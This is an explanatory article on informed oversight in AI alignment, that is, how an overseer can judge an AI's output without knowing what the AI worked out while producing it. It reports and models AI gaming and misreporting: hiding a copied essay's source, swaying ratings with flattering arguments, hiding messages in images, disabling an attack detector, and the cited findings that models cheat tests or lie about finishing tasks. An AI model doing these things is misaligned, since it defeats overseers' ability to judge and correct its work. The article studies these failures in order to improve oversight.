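# Informed oversight: judging an AI's output without being biased by the AI's own computation

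## What is informed oversight?

Informed oversight is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what the people responsible for them want. It arises when someone has to judge an AI's work without information the AI gained while doing it. For example, a person grading an essay or a business plan sees only the finished piece, but the AI that wrote it also had its sources, the alternatives it rejected and the weaknesses it found, some of which is relevant to the piece's quality. The main proposal is for the AI to provide a report with each output. The report should include whatever in the AI's own working matters to the output's value, and leave out whatever would only bias the judge.

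The difficulty is most serious in training. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system makes an attempt, the attempt gets a numerical score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In chess the rules determine the reward, but no rule does this for an essay or a research plan, so someone rates the output and the rating serves as the reward. Training then raises the rating, but it improves the work only to the extent that the rating tracks quality.

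This makes misjudgements more harmful than they are in ordinary life. A teacher who occasionally overrates a bad essay does little harm, because her pupils can't easily work out which bad essays she overrates. In training, however, any kind of output that the overseer reliably overrates earns extra reward, so the system learns to produce more of it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which deals with AI agents that carry out alignment research themselves, argues that optimisation pressure concentrates the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and lists this among its reasons to expect undetected errors.

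### The setting

Call the AI A and the overseer B. The overseer may be a person, another AI, or people working with AI help. The rest of the notation is short:

- x is the task.
- z is the internal computation: everything A worked out or used on the way to its output, whether or not it can put it into words.
- y is the output, which may be an answer, a plan or an action.
- r is the report: what A tells B about z, besides y itself.
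- U is the true value of y, meaning how good it really is by B's own standards. B can only estimate it.
- B(x, y, r) is the rating, B's estimate of U, and A receives it as its reward.

(Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who posed the problem, used z in his 2016 post for the explanation that the AI gives. Here the explanation is r, and z is the computation behind it.)

*Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016), an entry in the wiki of the web forum LessWrong, gives a condition under which seeking a high rating amounts to seeking a high true value, U. The rating must be an "efficient" estimate of U relative to A, which means roughly that A cannot predict, from everything it knows, whether B will rate an output too high or too low. An efficient rating can still be inaccurate. If neither A nor B has any idea whether readers will care about an essay in twenty years, B may misjudge it badly,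 but A cannot exploit the error because it cannot predict it. A can exploit B's errors when it has information that B lacks and can tell from it that a certain output will be rated above its true value.

One remedy is to let B look at z directly, but jessicat notes that B must then understand something about how A's mind is built. For a large neural network, z is a huge set of numbers that nobody can simply read through. This makes r attractive, because it can be short and in a form that B understands.

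### A copied essay

Christiano illustrated the problem with plagiarism. An AI asked for an original piece of criticism can take an existing piece, reorder it, change the wording and submit it. An overseer who reads the result can't tell it was copied unless she knows the source or has a pointer to it. With the pointer, the check is easy. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, makes the same point with a novel, where a simple rewriting scheme could defeat a text search but the copying would still be plain to anyone who compared the two books.

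Even a suspicious overseer needs the pointer. Suppose, for illustration, that the best essay the AI can write by itself is worth 6 out of 10, and that a disguised copy of a brilliant critic's essay reads like a 9 but is worth 0 because the task was to be original. The overseer believes that one essay in ten is a copy, can't tell which, and marks everything down by a tenth. The AI's own essay gets 5.4 and the copy gets 8.1, so training favours copying. If she instead assumes that nine essays in ten are copies, the ratings drop to 0.6 and 0.9, and the copy is still ahead. Applying the same discount to both essays never reverses their order. If she discounted only the brilliant essays, she would punish an AI that had honestly written one.

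One line in the report naming the source is enough to reverse the order. The copy's score falls to 0 and the AI's own essay gets its full 6, as long as the overseer can rely on the report to name a source whenever there is one.

The missing source is an example of omission error, a misjudgement that happens because the overseer lacks information the AI had. How hard the error is to fix depends on where the source is in z. If the AI fetched the essay from a database, a log of its lookups will show that. If the AI learned the essay during its original training and reproduces it from its weights (the numbers that store what a network has learned), there is no such log, and the AI may be unable to identify where its sentences come from.

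The overseer can also misjudge an essay even when she has its source. Suppose the AI names the essay it copied, then adds three fluent paragraphs arguing that all criticism builds on earlier criticism and that this piece transforms its source. The overseer would have given 0 after comparing the texts on her own, but she now gives 7, though the paragraphs contain no evidence of originality. This is sway, a change in the rating caused by what the AI shows and not by any evidence in it. If the AI had pointed to a section that really was new, the higher rating would have been deserved and would not count as sway. Sway can also lower a rating. A scrupulous AI that lists forty works to which its essay merely alludes may make an original piece look derivative.

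Omission error and sway are easy to confuse because both produce a wrong rating through what the AI put in its report or left out. They need opposite remedies, since telling the overseer more about z reduces omission error but gives the AI more chances to sway the overseer. One way to tell them apart is that the error is one of omission if another fact from z would have corrected the rating, and sway if the same facts in neutral wording would have. A single report can produce both, as when the AI hides the essay's source and argues at length that the essay is original.

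A natural standard for whether a report includes enough is that it screens off the internal computation: given the task, the output and the report, nothing more in the computation would change the best estimate of the true value. In the essay case, a report that identifies every borrowed passage and its source comes close. The order in which the AI considered its adjectives is also part of the computation, but knowing it would not change a sensible estimate. "Screening off" is the standard term from probability theory; Christiano and Taylor and colleagues speak simply of explanations and reports. The standard concerns the best estimate that somebody could form from the task, output and report. Even when a report meets it perfectly, the AI's phrasing may still lead a real overseer to reject the right answer.

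### Where the idea comes from

Christiano described the problem in two posts in February and March 2016. The LessWrong entry, last edited on 24 March 2016, points readers to his writing on "adequate oversight" and on the informed oversight problem, and describes the difficulty as a serious obstacle to approval-directed agents. Christiano proposed these as AI systems that choose whatever action their overseer would rate highly, instead of pursuing a goal written down in advance. The proposal relies on the assumption that a smarter party with time to think can adequately judge a simpler one, and informed oversight began as a doubt about that assumption.

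In the same year, Taylor and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made informed oversight one of eight research topics for aligning advanced machine learning systems. They asked how to train a system so that its actions help an intelligent overseer assess its performance accurately. They distinguished this problem from "scalable oversight", which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had described. They use that term for cases where feedback is so hard to get that an overseer can check only a little of what the system does. Informed oversight deals with systems that are complex and may be deceptive, and it remains a problem even when feedback is easy to get.

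The line between the two is not perfectly sharp. An overseer with an unlimited budget could find the source of the copied essay without the AI's help by comparing it with every text ever published. But often even an unlimited budget can't supply the missing information, because that information may be recoverable only from the AI.

Taylor and colleagues proposed studying a set-up, which they credited to Christiano and later work has kept, in which the system produces an action together with a report that helps the overseer evaluate it. For a story, the report might list the literary works it refers to or copies from. They wanted the report to be as informative as possible, even when it lowers the action's score by, for example, exposing plagiarism. This aim is in tension with a reward that depends on the score. They described a mixed training objective that rewards the action for a favourable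 evaluation and the report for being informative, though whether training can achieve both is a separate question.

Another open problem is what form the report should take. An overseer can use a list of sources to catch plagiarism, but not to catch steganography (hiding a secret message inside an innocent-looking file such as a picture) or a kind of bad behavior that nobody has thought of yet. The designer has to choose a kind of report before knowing what it will need to reveal. It is easy to define the report as containing "whatever matters", but Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know what space of reports would be open-ended enough to include it.

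Christiano later added a note that he no longer considered informed oversight the most serious problem. But the idea appeared in a much more prominent place nine years later.

### What counts as knowing

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm from AI that matches or exceeds the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Informed oversight is the principle behind their approach to misalignment, which they define as an AI knowingly causing harm against its developers' intent. Under this principle, overseers rule out misalignment if they both know everything the AI "knew" when it produced its output and always correctly endorse the outputs.

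The argument relies on the idea of an intrinsic reason. On this account, an AI system produces a misaligned output for reasons that lie inside the system or its training process, and that its designers would not endorse. An overseer who knows everything inside the system therefore knows those reasons, and if she also judges correctly, she will refuse her endorsement. Omission error occurs when the overseer lacks some of this knowledge. Sway is one cause of incorrect judgement, but she may also judge incorrectly because she is tired, confused or short of time to think.

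Shah and colleagues use the word "knew" very broadly. It covers any factor that the AI system could in principle predict, including factors that it can't put into words. If researchers could train a probe (a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity) to detect the factor, the AI counts as knowing it. Rules of thumb that training has built into the system count as well. Shah and colleagues compare these to a person's unconscious biases, which shape what the person does even though the person can't report them. In this sense, a lending system that marks down applicants from a minority group "knows" that it does so, even if it would deny it when asked.

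In one of their scenarios, developers train an AI to trade shares, reward it for profits and penalise it whenever they catch it trading on inside information. Training may select for a system that "honestly believes" its trades were legitimate, perhaps because it forgets the fraudulent step. Such a system could report sincerely on its trades and still leave out the fraud. Yet some part of it may track which actions its overseers will catch, and by this definition that information is part of what the AI knows. Informed oversight therefore requires more than a truthful AI. The overseer needs whatever in z is relevant to the value of the output, including information the AI cannot access when it describes itself.

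Shah and colleagues note that the principle does not cover harm the AI did not know about. They imagine an AI that is asked to design a new compound, which turns out to have destructive properties nobody expected, like Kurt Vonnegut's fictional "ice-nine". Even a complete view of the AI's computation would not have revealed the cause of the harm, because it lies in the environment. They class such cases as mistakes, to be handled by other means, such as staged deployment, separate checks on actions before anyone carries them out, and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes.

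This limit matters little for training, because the AI can't exploit a harm it could not foresee to earn an undeserved rating. That is why an efficient rating in jessicat's sense may miss such a harm. The limit matters more to people who live near the laboratory, since the harm could still affect them. It is also not entirely clear which harms count as foreseeable. If the AI held all the facts from which the danger followed but never drew the conclusion, it could "in principle" have predicted the harm. The wide definition seems to count that as knowledge, whereas the ice-nine example suggests it is a mistake. Shah and colleagues do not settle the point. They say they don't know whether informed oversight will be effective in practice, and they leave open possibilities ranging from today's methods of training on human feedback being largely sufficient to effective oversight of superhuman systems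 being impossible.

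## Why can an overseer smarter than the AI still misjudge its output?

An overseer who has seen everything the AI has seen, and who reasons better, ought to be able to judge its work. Christiano argued for this in his 2016 post on adequate oversight. He treats both as perfect Bayesians, who give every possibility a probability and revise those probabilities exactly as the mathematics requires when evidence comes in. Both start from the same probabilities, and the overseer has all of the AI's evidence and more. If she rates each output at its expected true value, then an AI that seeks the highest rating is, given what it knows, making a good-faith effort to produce the best output.

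The proof takes one averaging step. Let a be the AI's evidence and b the overseer's, and let E[U(y) | b] be the value she expects output y to have, given b. That expectation is her rating. The AI doesn't know b, so it can only average over what b might be:

E[ rating of y | a ] = E[ E[U(y) | b] | a ] = E[ U(y) | a ]

The second equality follows from the law of iterated expectations. If someone averages a better-informed person's estimates over everything that person might know, they get the estimate they already had. So the output with the highest expected rating also has the highest expected true value.

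Suppose an AI must choose between two bridge designs. A stone bridge is worth 10 if the soil is firm and 0 if it is soft. The AI thinks the soil is firm with probability 60%, so it values this design at 6. A wooden bridge is worth 5 on any soil. The overseer has a soil survey the AI hasn't seen. As far as the AI can tell, there is a two-thirds chance that the survey raises her probability of firm soil to 80%, and a one-third chance that it lowers it to 20%. She will therefore rate the stone bridge at either 8 or 2, and the average weighted by those chances is again 6. The AI knows she will disagree with its estimate but can't predict in which direction, so it submits the design it believes is better.

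A smarter overseer can be relied on to judge an AI's output correctly only if she has *all* of the AI's evidence. Knowing more in total is not enough. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives an example where one piece is missing. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed and that the grab will probably topple the stack, but the human operator can't read the sensors. She values the grab at +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, and she puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so her estimate is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49. She would step in only if she put that chance above about 34%, so she lets the robot go ahead, even though the grab is worth −840 given the sensor data.

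The robot and the operator in Tong's model share the same reward, so neither is dishonest. The robot could ask her to intervene, at a penalty of 100, but it doesn't because it expects her to allow the grab anyway. If both understood a request as a sign of danger, she would stop the grab. A better sensor display would also solve the problem, because the operator is missing an observation. Oversight is harder when the overseer has every observation the AI has but still lacks something the AI knows.

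### Facts that take work to find

A perfect Bayesian sees every logical consequence of its evidence at once. Shown the number 8,633, it would immediately know that this is 89 × 97. Real reasoners, however clever, have to work such things out. The factorization is a logical fact, meaning one that follows from what everybody already knows, so finding it takes computation but no new evidence.

An AI that picks 89 and 97, multiplies them and submits 8,633 knows the factors because it started from them. An overseer who sees only the product has to search for them. She can factor a four-digit number by hand in a few minutes. If the product has six hundred digits, a computer can still do the multiplication in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a way for ordinary computers to recover the factors in a human lifetime.

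This breaks the averaging step. The overseer's rating reflects her observations and what she has worked out from them, but not what only the AI has worked out. So even if she has seen more and thought longer, her evidence is no longer finer than the AI's in the sense the proof needs. jessicat attributes the problem to the thoughts the AI has "in the course of selecting y". These thoughts are about the output the overseer must judge, and may be why the AI chose it. Thinking a hundred times as much as the AI doesn't help her if she doesn't happen to work out the same fact.

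One of jessicat's examples is a Sudoku puzzle, in which the solver fills a grid so that no digit repeats in any row, column or box. The AI has to fill in only some of the empty cells, and its answer is good if those cells belong to some complete solution. An honest AI solves the whole puzzle and submits part of the solution, while a lazy one enters digits that break no rule so far. The example needs a puzzle with many solutions and a grid too large to search, because the overseer could solve an ordinary newspaper puzzle, which has only one solution, and compare. With the larger puzzle, she can still find solutions of her own, but most won't match the AI's cells, and she can't infer from this whether some other solution does. She can't tell the honest answer from the lazy one, so she has to give both the same rating, although the honest one took far more work.

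A cleaner example uses a one-way function, whose output is quick to compute from an input but which nobody can feasibly run backwards to find an input that gives a particular output. SHA-256, a standard function in computer security that turns any text into a string of 256 ones and zeros, seems to behave like this, though nobody has proved that any one-way function exists. Suppose the overseer wants a string that the function produces from some input beginning with 111. The AI chooses such an input, applies the function and submits the result. To the overseer it looks like any other string of 256 ones and zeros, so she could be far more intelligent than the AI and still have no good way to set its reward.

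jessicat then reverses the task. Now the overseer wants a string that does *not* come from any short input beginning with 111. An honest AI can toss a coin 256 times and will almost certainly succeed. A dishonest AI can run the function on a forbidden input and submit what comes out, and the overseer can't tell the two apart. In this case she could insist that the AI generate its string in a provably random way, for instance from coin tosses that she supplies. But as jessicat notes, that remedy doesn't seem to carry over to tasks that are much different. An overseer who wants a good essay can't ask for a random one.

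A less artificial example with the same structure is an AI that produces pictures of cats, some of which carry a hidden message that nobody can distinguish from noise without the key. The overseer values the pictures without messages, but she can't tell which those are, so she has to score all the pictures alike. If the score is low, the AI gets no credit for a picture without a message, and if it is high, the AI gets full credit for a picture with one. By assumption, examining the pictures more closely doesn't help. She would need the key, or some trace of the AI having used one.

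These four cases look alike to the overseer, but they differ in what the AI could prove. According to a comment below jessicat's entry, in the Sudoku puzzle and the task that asks for a string from an input beginning with 111, the AI can prove that its answer is good by providing the rest of the grid or the input, which the overseer can check quickly. The overseer can therefore refuse to reward answers that come without such a proof. With the pictures and the reversed task, a bad answer can be shown to be bad with a short proof, which the AI has good reason to withhold, but there is no short proof that a good answer is good. The comment adds that realistic tasks have many arguments on both sides, so the overseer needs some way to draw out the negative ones. The copied essay is a case of this kind, because the AI could prove copying by naming one source but could not prove originality with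 any list of sources.

Besides what it calculates deliberately, the AI knows rules of thumb that it learned in training. The cryptographer Wei Dai suggested to Christiano that the overseer might learn them too if she could look at the same training data. Christiano thought this was a reason not to give up on informed oversight, but no guarantee that it would work, since she may be unable to learn from the data what the AI learned.

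The overseer therefore needs to be better informed than any particular simpler computation, a property that *Towards formalizing universality* calls *ascription universality*. An overseer with this property would know whatever a simpler AI knew, including what the AI found by thinking. It is an open question whether large teams of people, with AI help, could ever have this property, because some reasoning may work but be fundamentally beyond human understanding. The overseer doesn't, however, have to understand every step of the AI's computation. In Christiano's example, a linear regression fits a straight line to data much more easily than its user could by hand, but it probably knows nothing that she doesn't.

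### Counting the work

Christiano also described the difficulty using an oracle, a black box that reveals information only by answering queries. This lets us count exactly how much work each party does. Here is a small model of this kind.

The AI must submit a string that passes a test, and only one string in 2²⁰ (about a million) passes. It can do this honestly by trying strings until one passes, which takes about a million queries on average. It can also cheat with one query to a second oracle, which takes any 20-bit seed x and returns a string that passes the test but has a flaw that makes it worthless. The overseer would naturally run the test on the string she receives, but both kinds of string pass.

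If the AI has a budget of a thousand queries per task, the honest method succeeds in about one task in a thousand, while the cheat succeeds every time. So training will reinforce the cheat, even if the AI has no wish to deceive.

The overseer can catch it by brute force. She feeds every possible seed to the shortcut oracle and looks for the submitted string among the answers, which takes up to 1,048,576 queries for each string she checks. An overseer with enough resources could do that. But with 40-bit seeds she would need about a trillion queries, and with 100-bit seeds about 10³⁰, while cheating would still take only one. No fixed advantage over the AI would therefore protect her at every seed length. If she had the seed, she could check the string with one query.

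Oracles are a strong assumption because they remove every clue except the answers to queries. Real outputs have structure, and botched or copied work often looks odd to an expert, even one who couldn't have said in advance what to look for. The model therefore shows that a much stronger overseer can be unable to judge an output, but not how often this will happen with essays, programs or research plans.

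### Choosing what looks best

An overseer might try to correct for her mistakes by giving every output a lower score. Whether this works depends on what the AI knows about those mistakes.

Suppose the true values of an AI's outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The overseer's errors have the same distribution and are independent of the true values, and her rating is the sum of the two. The AI produces 100 outputs and submits the one with the highest rating. Ratings have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the largest of 100 draws is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning rating averages about 3.5. Because value and error vary equally, each accounts on average for half of the winning rating, and the winner's true value averages only about 1.8.

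Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse. The highest-rated output is usually one that the overseer overrated by chance, even if nobody tried to fool her. The effect is fairly harmless. If she halves every rating, she will be right on average, and the AI's choice is still good, since 1.8 is far better than the average output. The halved rating is also an efficient estimate in jessicat's sense, as long as the AI can't see the errors in her ratings.

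If the AI knows where the ratings err, we can compare an AI that picks the output with the greatest true value to one that picks the output with the greatest rating error. These errors may also be easier to find than quality, just as a flattering phrase is easier to write than a discovery is to make. In the last row of the table, we therefore assume that the AI can search 10,000 outputs for errors in the time it needs to produce 100 serious attempts.

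| What the AI submits | Average rating | Rating after halving | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rating out of 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Highest true value out of 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Largest error out of 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Largest error out of 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same average rating, although one AI did excellent work and the other did nothing of value. Halving both ratings would underrate the excellent work and still overrate the worthless work. As with the copied essay, a uniform discount leaves the order of the ratings unchanged, so the large search for errors still gets the highest rating. Subtracting 3.9 from every rating would bring that search's worthless output down to the correct 0, but would give the excellent work −1.4. The right correction depends on how the AI chose its output, which the overseer can't determine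 from the rating alone.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives reasons to expect the bad rows of the table in practice, even though real errors don't follow a neat bell curve. The paper concerns research tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Training concentrates errors where the first reviewer tends to miss them, and a second reviewer may well miss them too, because human reviewers share many of their biases. This can happen even if the AI is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own.

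Training can concentrate an AI's remaining errors among those reviewers tend to miss, as the paper describes, without making the work worse. If an AI's work contains 80 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%, then training that removes errors in proportion to how often reviewers catch them leaves 8 obvious and 18 subtle errors. Subtle errors have risen from a fifth of the total to more than two-thirds, and the share of errors that reviewers catch has fallen from 74% to about 35%. Yet the work has improved, because the number of errors reviewers miss has fallen from 26 to 17. Concentration by itself makes a clean review less reassuring than it was before training. The work gets worse only if training also adds errors, which it will do where an error raises the rating.

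There is some evidence that AIs are under pressure to look successful. The paper cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time when a coding task is impossible, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 lies about having completed such a task in 29% of samples. People caught these errors, and the paper accepts that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, so we can't use these findings to estimate how many subtler errors went unnoticed.

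The paper adds that even without this pressure, reviewers may miss AI errors because they don't resemble the human errors reviewers know to look for. For example, an AI doing research might save a test for secret scheming in a file whose name reveals its purpose to the model being tested, a mistake a human colleague would be unlikely to make. Reviewers will also have more work to check, and may face arguments that rely on concepts no human has.

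### Rewarding only what the overseer understands

Dai asked Christiano why the overseer couldn't avoid this problem by giving a low rating to any action whose rationale she doesn't understand. The AI would then perform no better than its overseer, but this limit needn't be permanent, because Christiano's wider plan was to strengthen the overseer step by step by letting her work with copies of the AI, which he calls amplification. Dai suggested that if amplification wasn't enough, the AI could explain its rationale to give the overseer a hint.

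Christiano replied that it isn't clear what "understanding an action" would mean. Any real action has many consequences that the overseer understands and many she doesn't. She can't rule out consequences she doesn't understand, so a strict rule would have her reject everything, including doing nothing. And if an action is bad for a reason she hasn't grasped, she can't know to mark it down.

The strict rule therefore fails, but Dai also suggested a looser one, in which the overseer asks how much she would approve of the action if she had thought of it herself. She would sometimes approve of actions that turn out badly, but so do people who make their own decisions. Christiano answered that people who make sophisticated decisions themselves generally understand why the decisions work. The exceptions, he said, are people who were lucky or ran a very powerful search, and such a search is frightening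 for the same reason. The table above supports him. When the overseer happens upon an idea herself, her error in judging it is ordinary and as likely to count against the idea as for it. If an AI picked the idea from thousands because she would approve of it, her error may be enormous and in the idea's favour, and judging the idea as though it were her own ignores how it was picked.

Christiano also replies that an overseer who rewards only what she understands has to forgo some useful actions. Some actions reliably turn out well even though it is very hard to find out why, and he thinks that much intelligent human behaviour may depend on regularities of this kind. Amplification might eventually let her understand these actions, but by then the AI would be capable of more sophisticated ones, and she would be as far behind as before.

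Dai asked why the overseer couldn't just observe that an action works. Doctors similarly prescribe a drug on the strength of trials before anyone can explain its effect. Christiano objected that the overseer would again lack whatever the AI knows about why an action only *looked* successful. He imagined an AI that protects a computer network and earns its reward whenever the network's owner concludes that nobody has attacked it. The easiest way for the AI to produce this conclusion may be to disable whatever would have detected an attack. Drug trials are more trustworthy because nobody chose the drug for its ability to produce misleading results.

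As Dai pointed out, people run this risk without any AI. Somebody with an imperfect attack detector might try several defences, find one that merely confuses the detector, and use it everywhere because it seemed to work. Christiano had already conceded that reasoning from past success carries this risk but is too important to exclude. This weakens his claim that people understand their own sophisticated decisions. The AI then differs from the person in degree, since a capable AI may search through a vast number of defences rather than a handful, and the more it searches, the larger the errors it can find.

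Christiano accepted that hints can help, but argued that the overseer sometimes needs a hint about why an action is *bad*, which an AI optimizing for approval won't give. He also thought a hint might not be enough to convey the AI's knowledge if that knowledge consists of complicated regularities from its training data.

Christiano acknowledged during the exchange that he had been defending two different claims: a cautious overseer makes the AI uncompetitive, and an overseer who fixes that by rewarding apparent success makes it unsafe. He has a strong case that rewarding apparent success is dangerous. His case against the cautious overseer is weaker, because it depends on how much useful behaviour rests on reasons that nobody can follow, and he offered no measure of that. It also depends on competition. Christiano agreed with another participant that human-level reasoning about what is good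 would be fine if nobody else were building AI systems with more powerful reasoning. A developer without competitors could adopt a loose version of Dai's rule and accept the loss of performance, but one in a close race would be under pressure to reward actions it can't explain.

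## What must a report contain, and what may it leave out?

An overseer who doesn't want to reward work she can't explain needs the AI to tell her what she is missing, but not everything it worked out. A report must pass a test of sufficiency before it makes sense to ask what to cut.

### When a report is enough

A report r screens off the internal computation z when the true value U is independent of z given the task, the output and the report:

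P(U | x, y, r, z) = P(U | x, y, r)

In other words, the rest of z would not change anybody's probabilities for U. The AI computes r from z, so somebody who has z learns nothing further from r. Together these two facts give

E[U | x, y, r] = E[U | x, y, r, z] = E[U | x, y, z].

The first equality is screening off, and the second holds because r adds nothing to z. The overseer's best estimate is therefore the same as the one the AI's full knowledge supports. If she uses this estimate as her rating, the AI cannot predict whether the rating is too high or too low, so the rating is efficient in jessicat's sense. This is an application of standard probability, not a published definition of informed oversight. Statisticians call a summary with this kind of property a sufficient statistic.

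Suppose a magazine editor asks an AI for an original essay. Publishing it is worth 6 on average if it is original and −12 if the AI copied it, because the magazine will have to apologise. The internal computation holds four facts:

- whether the AI copied the essay, which it does one time in four;
- the order in which it drafted the essay's three parts;
- whether it was confident or unsure about the result;
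- which of four flattering justifications it composed for the essay.

The AI's confidence depends on whether it copied the essay, but the drafting order and the choice of justification do not. The AI is confident in 90% of the essays it copies, because a celebrated critic wrote them, and in 50% of the essays it writes itself.

These facts can combine in 2 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 96 ways. Without a report, the editor values the essay at 0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 12 = 1.5. A one-bit report of "copied" changes her estimate to −12, and one of "not copied" changes it to 6. Given that bit, nothing else in z can change her estimate, so the report doesn't need to specify which of the 96 combinations is true.

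Information that is screened off can still be relevant on its own, as the AI's confidence shows. If the editor learned only that the AI was confident, the probability of copying would rise from 25% to 37.5%, and her estimate would fall to −0.75. If she learned only that the AI was unsure, the probability would fall to about 6%, and her estimate would rise to about 4.9. But once she knows whether the AI copied the essay, learning its confidence doesn't change her estimate any further.

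Many other reports also pass the test, including, trivially, the whole of z. A single number, the AI's honest estimate of U, also passes, because the editor's best estimate would then be that number. But the test concerns only how much information the report carries, not whether the overseer can check it, and an AI with something to hide would report 6 every time. A report that names the source of a copied essay is more useful than the bare figure −12, although both lead to the same rating, because the editor can compare the essay with its source.

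The condition also doesn't account for what the editor knows and the AI doesn't. Suppose the AI's notes record that the opening anecdote comes from a certain memoir. The AI leaves this out of the report as a minor detail, but the editor has read that the memoir's author invented most of it. If w stands for her private knowledge, the report has to make U independent of z given x, y, r *and* w. A report that meets the original condition can still fail this one, and the AI can't tell which details matter to the editor without knowing what she knows. This is a reason to include more than the AI considers relevant, or to let the overseer ask questions.

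Logical facts cause another difficulty. A perfect Bayesian could judge a string produced by a one-way function from the string alone, so even an empty report would pass. Real overseers can be unsure how a calculation will come out, and the probabilities in the condition have to reflect that. Ordinary probability theory doesn't cover this kind of uncertainty, so in these cases the equations show what a report should achieve but don't prove that it does.

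### Why leave anything out?

If the whole of z always passes, the AI could hand it all over. A 1967 theorem by the statistician I. J. Good seems to support this. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and its history. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. For example, a horse may have one chance of winning given its jockey and another given its jockey and its recent form, and both figures are correct relative to their evidence.

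Good's answer concerns somebody who has to choose an act and can first make an observation that costs nothing. Let f(j, k) be the probability that she observes result k, multiplied by the expected value of act j given that result. If she chooses without looking, she must pick one act for all the results, and the best she can expect is the left-hand side below. If she looks first, she can pick the best act for each result, which gives her the right-hand side:

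max over j of Σₖ f(j, k) ≤ Σₖ max over j of f(j, k)

The right-hand side can't be smaller, because she can still choose the same act whatever she sees. It is larger unless one act is best for every result.

The editor can publish the essay or reject it, and rejecting it has a value of 0. If she updates correctly and publishes whenever her estimate is positive, she can expect the following.

| Contents of the report | Her estimate of the essay | Average gain per essay |
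|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Drafting order | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Confidence | −0.75 or 4.9 | 1.95 |
| Copied or not | −12 or 6 | 4.5 |
| All four facts | −12 or 6 | 4.5 |

More information never lowers the overseer's gain. Good extended this point to evidence already on file by treating looking something up in a record as another observation, worth making if it takes almost no effort. An AI's report is a record of this kind. An overseer will seldom learn anything from it with certainty, but that alone doesn't justify withholding information. Graves (1989) proved the same result in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* for people who update on uncertain information using a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey.

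But Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim and examines the proof's assumptions. The proof assumes that the reader updates exactly as probability theory requires, that looking uses none of her time or other resources, and that looking doesn't affect what she is judging. Each of these assumptions can fail for an overseer.

Suppose the editor takes confidence as a good sign, as people often do, and publishes only the essays that the AI was confident about. These make up 60% of the total and are worth −0.75 each, so she averages −0.45 over all the essays, compared with 1.5 if she had never heard about the confidence. The information about confidence was true and relevant, and an ideal reader would have gained from it. Her error is sway, because what the AI showed her raised her rating when it was evidence for a lower one.

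The flattering justification can do harm even when the report also includes the one bit that matters. If it persuades her to publish a third of the essays she knows are copied, her average falls from 4.5 to 3.5. Neutral wording would prevent this without removing any evidence.

These cases suggest that once a report includes whether the AI copied the essay, it should leave out the AI's confidence, which can't help even an ideal reader and may mislead a real one. The choice is harder if the AI can't tell whether it copied, because its confidence is then the best evidence available. Leaving it out makes a careful editor 0.45 worse off per essay but a careless one 1.95 better off. How much to withhold therefore depends on how badly real overseers misread what they see, which experiments would have to measure.

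The other two assumptions also fail. A large network's computation is far too long to read, so handing over z is impractical even if every number in it is harmless. And in training, the overseer's reading affects what she will read later, whereas Good assumes that observing the world doesn't change it. If an overseer marks down every essay whose author recorded doubts about it, training will favour an AI that records no doubts, whether or not its essays improve. She might get better information in the long run by leaving some notes unread, or by reading them without letting them affect the reward.

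People also withhold evidence for reasons unrelated to the accuracy of a decision. Schurz, in *The requirement of total evidence*, discusses an apparent conflict between using all one's evidence and avoiding discrimination, for example over information about an applicant's sex. Good's theorem doesn't resolve this conflict, because it counts only the expected utility of the person who decides. If an overseer cares about things other than the accuracy of her ratings, those could likewise give her reasons to leave something out of a report.

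### A summary chosen to persuade

An AI that chooses what to tell an ideal Bayesian can lead her to decisions she would reject if she knew more, even though she can't be swayed. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to carry out, but he must report its result truthfully.

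The judge would acquit everybody if there were no investigation, and would convict 30 people after a complete one. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and also 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminating result then means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough to convict, so the judge convicts 60 people even though she knows exactly how the investigation works and reasons correctly.

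This is consistent with Good's theorem. The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everybody, so by her own standards the investigation has neither harmed nor helped her. A complete investigation would have given her 100 correct verdicts.

An AI could do the same with software. Suppose 30 of its 100 programs are sound, and it chooses a set of tests that all the sound programs and 30 of the faulty ones pass. An overseer who accepts any program with at least an even chance of being sound will accept all 60 that pass, half of them faulty. Her mistake is an omission error, because the results of a stricter test, if the AI has them, would correct it and neutral wording would not. The overseer would do better to decide for herself which tests the AI must run and report than to have it withhold more.

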